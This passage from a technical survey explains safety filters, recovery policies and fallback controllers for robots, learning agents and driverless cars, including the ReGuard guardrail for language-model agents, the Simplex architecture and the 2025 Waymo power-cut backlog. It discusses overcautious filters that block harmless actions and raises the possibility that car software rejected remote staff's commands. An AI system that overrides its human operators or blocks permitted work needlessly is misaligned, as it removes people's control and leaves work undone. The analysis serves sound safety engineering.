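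In one experiment, a real robot arm had to learn to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a motherboard. The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm out of near-failures, because random exploration so close to failure could have damaged the equipment. Each method then had three training sessions of three hours each. The table gives the success rate of the finished policy and the average number of unsafe events per session.

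| When the recovery policy takes over | Success rate | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 56 |
| High risk, according to an ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| High risk, according to the new critic | 66% | 32 |
| High risk or high uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

Triggering recovery on risk alone made training safer but did not improve the finished policy. Triggering it on uncertainty as well improved both, even though this added a second trigger for interrupting the arm. Fewer false alarms may partly explain this. In unfamiliar versions of the task, the ordinary critic flagged 35% of safe attempts, while the full method flagged only 9% and caught slightly more of the unsafe ones.

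*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains its critic with a heavier penalty for classifying a dangerous state as recoverable than for the opposite mistake. This makes missed dangers rarer but biases the critic towards intervening.

### Training the recovery policy and handing back control

Other successors kept the basic division but changed how the parts learn. *MESA* (2021) uses the same switching rule for agents that must adapt safely to changed conditions after learning from recorded data. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains the recovery policy in a separate stage before task training starts, using the negative of the critic's estimate as the reward at each step.

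In Recovery RL, control returns to the task policy as soon as the critic accepts its proposed action. If that policy then heads back to the cart, the robot may move back and forth without getting any closer to its goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) notes that frequent switching hinders exploration and slows learning. Its recovery policy therefore keeps control until the task policy can proceed for a set period without another intervention. Shithil and Liu also list repeated switching near failure as a limitation of their method early in training, though interventions became rarer as the task policy improved.

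A recovery policy can also make matters worse. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots with fixed recovery policies that took over whenever a robot tilted or sank too far from its normal posture. They adapted Recovery RL to PPO, a common training method that learns only from the current policy's own behaviour. The table gives the average number of falls over a full training run.

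| Robot | Recoveries that succeeded | Falls without recovery | Falls with adapted Recovery RL | Falls with SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97–100% | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 |
| Unitree Go1 | 97–100% | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 |
| Ant | 70–91% | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 |

On Ant, the adapted method caused more falls than having no recovery policy, and the robot barely learned to walk. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that the robot kept returning to dangerous states, where the recovery policy kept failing. On Go1, the adapted method prevented many falls but lost much of the reward. These results do not show how well the original Recovery RL would have worked, because the adapted version had no learned critic and because relabelling distorts the updates of a method like PPO, although it suits the kind of learner the original used.

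SafeExplorer did better on Ant mainly because it also trained the task policy to imitate the recovery policy in successful recoveries. All 10 runs with this training reached the paper's standard for success, compared with at most 2 of 10 without it. The task policy also became less dependent on the recovery policy, and still walked well with recovery switched off, though it sometimes fell.

The fall counts exclude falls during the training of the recovery policies. SafeExplorer cut falls on Ant by a factor of 43 compared with no recovery, but only by a factor of 2 if all the falls from recovery training are counted against a single training run. A designer who reuses the recovery policy can spread those falls over many runs. The researchers recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it, because weak ones roughly tripled the number of falls on another simulated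 robot.

### Recovery instead of refusal in language-model agents

Developers often add a guardrail to a language model. This is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. When the model is an agent that acts in the world, blocking an action can also be dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle at speed. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, replaces risky actions with safer ones.

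ReGuard learns from a margin ℓ, which is positive while the situation is safe and negative after a failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it is the amount of the budget left. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. If a car is 3 metres from an obstacle and its best route passes half a metre from it, the value is 0.5. If every route ends in a collision, the value is negative, even though the car has not hit anything yet. To estimate this value for each action, the guardrail trains on

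Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where z is the language model's internal representation of the text describing the situation, s′ is the next state of the world and the maximum is over the next action a′. If the estimate for a proposed action is zero or below, ReGuard substitutes the action it rates as safest. The critic in Recovery RL predicts what the agent will do next, whereas this one assumes the best possible response, as Goodall and Belardinelli recommend.

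Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it in three simulated settings. In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model used a written description to choose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how well different systems did when they controlled the car the whole time.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed | Safe actions judged unsafe |
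|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact data on the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |

ReGuard rarely classified a safe action as unsafe, but it detected only 56% of the unsafe ones because it overestimated its ability to recover later.

The researchers then let other language models drive, with ReGuard stepping in only when it predicted a failure. They compared it with a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely known guardrail. The classifier stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the fewest failures, but the car reached the goal no more often than with no guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driver. Giving the classifier a separate recovery policy did not help much, because it had learned to detect only actions that would cause a collision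 immediately, and by then it was often too late to steer away.

In the driving settings, the researchers trained ReGuard to stay safe and also to reach the far end of the road. They credit this second goal for its high success rate when it drove by itself. A recovery policy trained to reach a destination can steer round an obstacle in the right direction, but it has then learned part of the task.

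In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, while the model that ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. The score did not reflect whether the agent kept the items the customer most wanted, so the test measures safety but barely measures excess caution.

In the last setting, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. One version of the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent.

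| Driver | ReGuard | Reached the goal | Failed | Neither | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 44.9% | 54.7% | 0.4% | – |
| Ordinary | Yes | 64.2% | 25.4% | 10.4% | 62.1% |
| Needs urgency | No | 26.4% | 67.8% | 5.8% | – |
| Needs urgency | Yes | 41.6% | 57.1% | 1.3% | 72.4% |

The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action in advance, so this test mainly measures how well it could get the driver to take that action. With the ordinary driver, failures fell by more than half, but about a tenth of the runs then ended with neither a failure nor an arrival. Some of the prevented failures may therefore have become these incomplete runs rather than arrivals.

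ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. A simpler alternative is to let the agent correct itself. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for computer-use agents blocks an unsafe or irrelevant action and returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets an agent refuse or revise a flagged action, and the guardrail checks the revision. This works for a web form that doesn't change while the agent reconsiders, but a moving car would need a recovery action that is ready immediately.

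## Handing over to a trusted fallback controller

A learned recovery policy may fail when the robot needs it, whereas a fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly before using it. But a fallback that only brakes doesn't advance the task, so the robot's progress depends on how early the fallback takes over, how long it keeps control and where it leaves the robot.

### The Simplex architecture

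The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Its inventor, the computer scientist Lui Sha, explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts lists. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one, however faulty it is, and always get a correctly sorted list if a small verified program prevents it from altering the items, checks that its output is in order, and runs the slow program when the output is wrong or late.

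Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command to a machine is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the machine would still be within its stability limits after the command. If a command might lead to instability, the system rejects it, and "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt". His example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

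Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of that name, gives the reasoning for one simple backup instead of several complex ones. In Sha's model, the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that goes into developing it and k is a constant. If kt is 1, a program with a complexity of 1 and an effort of 5 has a reliability of 0.82. Splitting that effort between three versions that vote gives each version a reliability of 0.55, and the majority is right only 57% of the time, even if the versions fail independently. A program one tenth as complex reaches 0.90 with an effort of 1.

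The simple controller has to take over while it can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, keeps the machine in recoverable states from then on. These states form a safe set, but usually not the maximal one, because they depend on what one particular controller can do. A robot approaching a cart might be too close to stop but still able to steer round it. If the simple controller can only brake, that state is not recoverable, and the filter keeps the robot out of it.

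A common switching rule adds a margin for how much the state can change in one time step. If the corridor robot has a top speed of 2 m/s and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, it can travel 0.4 metres before the next decision. A fixed margin therefore has to be at least 0.4 metres, even when the robot is moving at only 0.1 m/s.

The recoverable states are also hard to compute, so engineers often settle for a simpler region inside them. In Sha's design, this is the largest ellipsoid that fits within the machine's limits and that the machine never leaves under the simple controller. The simple controller therefore takes over needlessly in any recoverable state outside the ellipsoid. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to reduce this caution on a wheeled robot that follows a path. They compute many regions in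 advance for different conditions, and the robot combines the relevant ones as it drives, so it need not always assume the worst conditions. It can also choose between several fallback controllers. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

### When to hand control back

In the traditional version of Simplex, the simple controller takes over permanently. That may suit faulty flight software, but a robot whose fallback is to brake would stop for the first cart it met and never move again. A filter for a learning agent therefore needs a rule for returning control to the agent.

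The obvious rule, used in Recovery RL, is to return control to the task policy as soon as its next action passes the check. In the table, the corridor robot is heading for a parked cart at 1 m/s. It makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, its fallback brakes at 1 m/s², and the task policy always proposes keeping the current speed. The filter allows this only if the robot could still stop in time after the step.

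| Time | Distance to cart | Speed | Distance after one more step at this speed | Distance needed to stop | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.80 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.50 m | Task policy |
| 0.2 s | 0.60 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | Fallback |
| 0.4 s | 0.42 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.26 m | 0.32 m | Fallback |
| 0.6 s | 0.28 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.18 m | Fallback |
| 0.8 s | 0.18 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.08 m | Task policy |
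| 1.0 s | 0.10 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.08 m | Fallback |
| 1.2 s | 0.04 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.00 m | 0.02 m | Fallback |

The fallback returns control at 0.8 seconds and takes it back one step later. The robot finally stops 2 centimetres behind the cart. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar effect in barrier filters, where rapid switching near the safety boundary makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

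The remedy, as with recovery policies, is to wait until another takeover is unlikely in the near future. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) returns control when

h ≥ mη|rate of change of h|,

where h measures how far the state is inside the recoverable region, η is the length of a time step and m is a number of steps greater than 1. (A second condition checks that the machine will also stay within its operating limits for m steps.) For the corridor robot, h can be the distance to the cart minus the distance needed to stop, which is 10 centimetres at 0.8 seconds. At a constant 0.4 m/s, it shrinks by 8 centimetres per step. With m = 2, the rule requires 16 centimetres, so the fallback keeps control and the robot stops once, 10 centimetres behind the cart.

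This rule doesn't affect safety, because the filter still checks every action after the handover. Designers can therefore choose m based on performance. A stricter version could guarantee that no takeover happens for m steps, but might leave the fallback in control longer than the designer wants.

### Simulating the fallback before each action

Computing recoverable states in advance quickly becomes impractical for machines with many moving parts, or for robots that meet new arrangements of obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a method that checks only the state the robot is about to enter. Before each action, a program simulates the task policy's proposed action for one step, then the fallback controller for up to N steps. If the fallback reaches a safe resting state without breaking a limit, the robot executes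 the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback acts. A predictive filter has to search for a new plan at each step, whereas this method only simulates an existing controller.

The safety proof works one step at a time. The robot starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can bring it safely to rest. If the proposal passes the check, the next state is also recoverable. If the proposal fails, the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable because it is on the fallback's safe path to rest. The proof requires an exact, deterministic model and accurate information about obstacles. If the simulation takes too long, the program can treat the proposal as unsafe, which preserves the guarantee but, as with a slow shield, makes the robot more cautious.

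Bastani's fallback has two parts, one that brings the machine to rest and one that keeps it there. He tested it on a simulated cart that had to move to the right at a steady speed while balancing a pole to within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. With both parts, the cart travelled less far than with the task policy alone. The task policy also kept the pole within its limit in this test, so the filter reduced the distance without improving safety. With only the second part, the cart hardly moved, because the filter confined it to states where it could already be held still. A limited fallback can therefore make a filter very restrictive, even if the fallback almost never takes control.

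The filter's benefit appeared when Bastani ran the cart for 1,000 steps, after training the task policy on runs of 200. The task policy alone was then unsafe almost all the time, but with the filter the pole stayed within its limit throughout.

Real machines also face random disturbances such as wind or friction, so a single simulation cannot show that the fallback will work. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the fallback many times and draw a box around the states it reaches at each step. An action passes only if all the boxes are within the limits and the last one is inside a region where the fallback can keep the machine stable.

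In tests on a cart with a pole and on two kinds of moving particle among obstacles, this filter prevented every violation, but on the hardest task the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. A version with a simpler fallback, based on a linear approximation of the machine's motion, was equally safe but took control more often and did much worse on the two tasks with nonlinear motion. The better fallback could bring the machine to safety from more states, so the filter could let the task policy act for longer.

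By the formula in Li and Bastani's proof, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% per step with 99% confidence would take about 600,000 simulations for machines like these, whose states consist of four numbers. Their experiments used 1,500, and reused the resulting boxes from one starting state for all the others. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold with these shortcuts. Even without the shortcuts, it would not ensure safety forever, because a large enough disturbance can come at any step.

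*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the known model with a statistical one that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Checking every training step with the filter takes up most of the training time.

### A fallback that also pursues the task

The robot behind the cart is safe, but it is no closer to the end of the corridor. One solution is a fallback controller that can already do the task, though not very well. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) starts with such a controller, for example one that can hover a helicopter. The agent first imitates it and then tries small random changes. If the agent reaches a state too different from those in its memory, the original controller steers it back to familiar ones. The agent then loses little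 progress during a takeover, but somebody has to supply a safe controller that can do the whole task.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, need only an ordinary fallback that brings the agent to rest. They measure what it costs the task by its recovery regret:

RR = E[I(s) × (V*(s) − Q*(s, fallback))].

Here I(s) is 1 if the fallback acts in state s and 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the best return possible from s, and Q*(s, fallback) is the return if the fallback acts once and the agent then behaves optimally. E is the average over the states the agent visits, with earlier states weighted more heavily.

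The regret at each step can be small even if the robot never moves again. Suppose the fallback holds the robot behind the cart for ever, 20 steps away from a reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best possible return is 8.18. Waiting for one step lowers it to 8.10, a regret of only 0.0818 before rounding. But the robot incurs this regret at every step, so the total discounted loss is 0.0818 / (1 − γ) = 8.18, the entire value of the crossing.

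To reduce this regret, Banerjee and colleagues added a planner. When the task policy's action fails the check, the planner looks for a sequence of n actions that maximizes the reward earned along the way plus the task policy's estimate of the return afterward. The agent executes the first action and then checks the task policy's next proposal. If the planner finds no sequence, the ordinary fallback acts.

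Every state in the plan must be one from which the ordinary fallback could still bring the agent to safety. This preserves the safety guarantee, but the agent keeps some of its earlier caution. The robot can now steer round the cart, but only along a route where it could brake to a halt at any point.

In each state where the planner acts, its action costs at most

2Bγ^n + ε.

B is the largest error in the task policy's value estimates at the end of the plan. The search error ε is how far the planner falls short of the best plan, and it approaches zero as the search becomes more thorough. If B is bounded, the regret shrinks at least as fast as γ^n, which Banerjee and colleagues describe as an exponential decrease. The decrease can still be slow. With γ = 0.99, a five-step plan, the length used in their main experiments, reduces the first term by only 5%. Halving it would take 69 steps, and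 the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Better value estimates reduce B directly, so the guarantee depends heavily on how well the task policy learns.

They tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows five of the eight tasks with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, the agent has to get through openings in rotating walls to reach its goal. The penalised learner is TD3, a standard training method, with a penalty for unsafe steps and no filter.

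| Task and type of motion | Overrides per episode: ordinary fallback | Overrides per episode: planner | Return: ordinary fallback | Return: planner | Return: penalised learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 | −5.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | −5.3 |
| One gate, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | −2.1 |
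| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −4.1 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 | −3.6 |

The fourth row shows that a filter can cause excess caution, as a penalty can. The penalised learner had no violations on that task, but its return was negative. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the penalised agents quickly learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles, and lost a little reward for every step they spent away from it. Agents with the ordinary fallback did only slightly better. Whenever one tried to enter the first gate, the fallback pushed it back out, and by the end of training most runs could not get past that gate. With the planner, the agents learned to get through both gates.

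Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planner cut the average number of overrides per episode from 90 to 21 (76%). (The paper's text gives averages of 124.1 and 24.7, which do not match its table.) With the ordinary fallback, overrides often became more frequent during training, because the task policy learned to head straight for the goal and repeatedly ran into the same obstacles. The planner helped much less with two wheels and moving obstacles.

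The method needs an exact model without random disturbances, and each planned step took about 0.4 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 40 centimetres in that time. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to shorten the delay considerably.

### Taking over from a pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) already saves lives by taking control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a Simplex system whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The pilot has the role that the task policy has in reinforcement learning. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the manoeuvre has to end with the aircraft still flying.

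The system acts very late. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) counts a training flight in which an F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn as the fourth confirmed save. According to AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the aircraft had been in a steepening dive for twenty seconds when the system took over at 2,670 metres. It was travelling at 335 metres per second with its nose almost 55 degrees below the horizon, and would have reached sea level in under ten seconds at that speed and angle. Pulling out of that dive with a steady turning acceleration of four times gravity takes about 1,200 metres of height.

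An earlier takeover would have left more room, but fighter pilots often dive steeply or fly low on purpose. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third. According to an introduction by the FAA VAIL project (the FAA is the US aviation regulator), the system does nothing unless the danger is clearly real and the system is clearly helping. Needless pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, or lead them to switch the system off. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

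This order of priorities means the system will fail to prevent some crashes. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 fatalities. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. These totals do not measure unwanted activations, which the requirements treat as a more serious fault than a missed crash.

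The system can take over this late because it has terrain maps, satellite positioning and a manoeuvre whose path it can predict. It also supervises a trained pilot who rarely needs it. An untrained task policy may propose something dangerous every few seconds, and a robot among pedestrians cannot reliably predict where they will walk next. A safety filter in either case has to act earlier, and will interrupt more actions that would have been harmless.

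### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over when its software cannot continue, so the usual fallback is to stop or pull over. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the intended result a minimal risk condition. Many cars can also ask remote staff for help.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could send remote staff a request to confirm that its decision was safe, and during the power cut so many cars did this that a backlog of requests formed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped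 in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo then suspended its service.

The city examined the failure at a hearing in March 2026. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve them manually. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

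Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. A calculation with invented figures shows how they can fail suddenly in a larger one. Suppose 1,500 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes, and remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at one signal in ten, staff receive at most 50 requests a minute and can keep up. At one signal in four, they receive up to 125, and the queue grows until about 540 cars are waiting, each for nearly seven minutes. In a real city, the waiting cars would also block others and lengthen the queue.

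Each request might be reasonable for a single car, but a power cut makes all the cars send requests at once, so testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He also raises the possibility that the cars' software rejected actions suggested by remote staff, in which case a filter would have overridden the people trying to get the cars moving again.

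Waymo first gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. At the hearing, the company apologised and said it had also adjusted the driving software, trained its emergency hotline staff further and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has per car. Without those figures, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the same backlog could form again.

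### When stopping is the hazard

Moving out of the way can be dangerous too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started the usual fallback of pulling over, which dragged her about 6 metres. The following month, Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash.

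Both fallbacks would have been sensible in other circumstances. A Waymo car would have blocked far less traffic if it had pulled over before the intersection, and the Cruise car would have done less harm if it had stood still in its lane.

Bastani's proof requires the fallback to reach a resting state that stays safe forever, without breaking any limit on the way. Each case failed one of these conditions. A car stopped in an intersection may be safe for a few seconds, but it becomes more dangerous as traffic builds up and ambulances need to get through. The Cruise car was heading for a suitable resting place, but its software did not detect the person under the car, so no check based on that information could have shown that the route was unsafe.

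Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a car may come to rest. He thinks a car that merely pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of automation instead of level 4.

Engineers could build such a rule into the switching condition. If an intersection does not count as an acceptable place to stop, the car may enter only when its fallback could get it out the other side. The car would then decide before entering whether it needs help, and could wait at the kerb for an answer. It would be more cautious before the intersection to avoid a worse stop inside it. Remote staff would still have to answer quickly, or waiting cars would queue along the kerb.

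A fallback for city streets therefore needs more than one manoeuvre. After a collision, the car should stay put until someone has checked underneath it, but at a dark traffic light it should clear the intersection and pull over. The fallback has to tell these situations apart, and engineers have to verify the software that does this as thoroughly as the brakes. This is difficult because recognising what has happened on a street is one of the complex tasks that Sha's simple controller was meant to avoid.

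## Training the task policy behind a filter

A filter changes what the task policy learns as well as what the robot does. When the corridor robot's task policy proposes driving at a cart and the filter slows the robot down, the policy receives the reward for an action it did not choose. Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach, but the training method still has to find a policy that performs that well.

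A task policy often learns well behind a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a planner learned to steer a drifting car. At first the filter corrected the planner heavily, and the car still strayed so far sideways that episodes ended early. Later the filter made fewer corrections, and the planner learned faster and earned more reward than a planner without a filter. Other agents have done much worse, partly because of what their training data contained for the steps where the filter intervened.

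### Four ways to record an override

Suppose the robot proposes driving towards a cart at 1.0 m/s. The filter reduces this to 0.4 m/s, and the robot earns a reward of 0.4 for its progress. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record such a step. The penalty in the table is the square of the correction, 0.6² = 0.36.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 |
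| Proposed action with a penalty | 1.0 m/s | 0.04 |
| Executed action | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 |
| Both, as two records | 1.0 m/s and 0.4 m/s | 0.04 and 0.4 |

On-policy methods, such as PPO, learn only from the current policy's recent behaviour. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and the calculation uses the probability with which the policy chose that action. They therefore need the action the policy proposed, not the filter's replacement. For example, if the policy nearly always proposes speeds close to 1.0 m/s and the filter lowers one to 0.4 m/s, recording 0.4 as the policy's choice distorts the calculation, because the policy would almost never have chosen it.

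Off-policy methods store past experience and estimate an action's value regardless of what chose it. They can also learn from the executed action, because the record correctly describes what happens at 0.4 m/s.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how a safety filter, which they call "run time assurance", affects training on a pendulum that had to stay upright for 200 steps. PPO agents that learned from executed actions scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it, while all the other PPO agents scored about 988 either way. Agents trained with SAC, an off-policy method, scored between 983 and 985 under every method of recording the filter's overrides.

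The damage was worse in a harder task, docking a spacecraft. PPO agents that learned from executed actions docked in fewer than 3% of tests, whichever filter was used. In one version, the filter's average correction was 12.8, although the thrusters accept only values from −1 to 1. The policy's proposals had apparently drifted far out of range. The training records didn't include the results of those proposals, so learning from them would not have corrected the drift.

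The same gap can affect off-policy learners. Recovery RL used an off-policy learner, which rarely succeeded when its training data recorded the executed action instead of the one the task policy proposed.

The advice for PPO also has an exception. Daneshmand and colleagues found that recording proposed actions distorted PPO's updates. Their recovery policies took control regardless of what the task policy proposed, so the updates assigned credit or blame to proposals that had made no difference. This may explain the conflicting results.

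Hamilton and colleagues also describe a richer record, left for future work, that would add an estimate of what would have happened if the robot had carried out the proposed unsafe action. Some filters already simulate this to judge the action, so the agent could learn about a crash without crashing.

### Many proposals, one action

Recording the proposed action creates a problem of its own. At 0.4 m/s, the limit in the example, the filter produces the same result for every faster proposal:

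```
propose 0.5 m/s --+
propose 0.7 m/s --+--> filter --> 0.4 m/s --> same next state, same reward
propose 1.0 m/s --+
```

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026). The three proposals have the same consequences, so the learner cannot tell them apart, and a plot of each proposal's value is flat above 0.4 m/s.

Aliasing does no harm if the robot should go as fast as the filter allows, since every excessive proposal produces the best safe speed. But suppose 0.2 m/s would be better, because it gives the cart time to move away. A policy that always proposes speeds close to 1.0 m/s never tries 0.2 m/s, and the flat curve provides no training signal toward lower speeds, so the robot keeps driving at the filter's limit.

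With two or more controls, aliasing usually hides only part of the information. If the filter limits the robot's speed to the right but not its forward speed, proposals with different forward speeds still lead to different actions. In a corner where the filter limits both, many combinations of proposed speeds can lead to the same action.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment. The training method then needs no changes: it sends out proposals and observes the results. Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. Training then uses the chain rule from calculus:

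effect of proposal on value = (effect of executed action on value) × (effect of proposal on executed action).

This makes aliasing worse, although it seems more informative. In the example, the last factor is 1 below the limit of 0.4 m/s and 0 above it. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s, the product is exactly zero, even if a slower speed would be much better. With the filter in the environment, the learner uses a neural network to estimate the value of each proposal. A perfect network would reproduce the flat curve, but a real network's errors may leave enough of a slope for the policy to improve.

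Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. The two designs also produce identical updates for one class of training methods, which includes A2C. These methods choose actions partly at random and use a value network that takes only the state as input, so it does not need to compare proposed actions. The analysis does not cover PPO or SAC, and it assumes there is always a single closest safe action.

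They compared the designs on four simulated tasks. Two were balancing tasks, with a pendulum and a quadrotor. In the third, a small robot had to find the shortest way to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always stood between it and the goal. In the fourth, the agent ran a building's battery and heat pump, trading electricity costs against indoor temperature.

The table shows average returns for TD3, a method whose policy always picks the same action in a given state. Returns closer to zero are better. The last two columns use the best setting tried for each task.

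| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Filter in environment, with override penalty | Filter in policy, with correction for aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without correcting for aliasing was clearly worse on three tasks, partly because several training runs never converged to a good policy.

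The researchers tried two corrections. One adds a term to each policy update that pulls the proposed action towards the executed one, but only as far as the edge of the safe range. The other trains an extra network to predict future override penalties, which can move proposals well inside that range. With the better of the two corrections, treating the filter as part of the policy did at least as well on every task as treating it as part of the environment, according to the researchers' statistical tests. The comparison slightly favours one design, because it uses the best of eight versions for that design and the best of four for the other.

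Training also took 3 to 12 times as long. The filter in the environment is the sensible starting point for most designers, and Markgraf and colleagues call it a strong baseline.

### How the replacement affects learning

Aliasing is most severe when the filter picks the closest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues tested three kinds of filter, with ten random starting points for each training algorithm, and found that simpler substitutes did better on average.

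A filter that picks the closest safe action replaces every unsafe proposal with an action at the edge of the safe range, so the agent gathers too much of its experience there and little from the middle. Krasowski and colleagues also noticed that an action at the edge often leaves few safe actions for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have hardly any safe actions left.

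Replacing an unsafe proposed action with a random safe one spreads the agent's experience over the whole safe range. On the quadrotor, this method earned the most reward and needed far fewer overrides than the method that substitutes the closest safe action.

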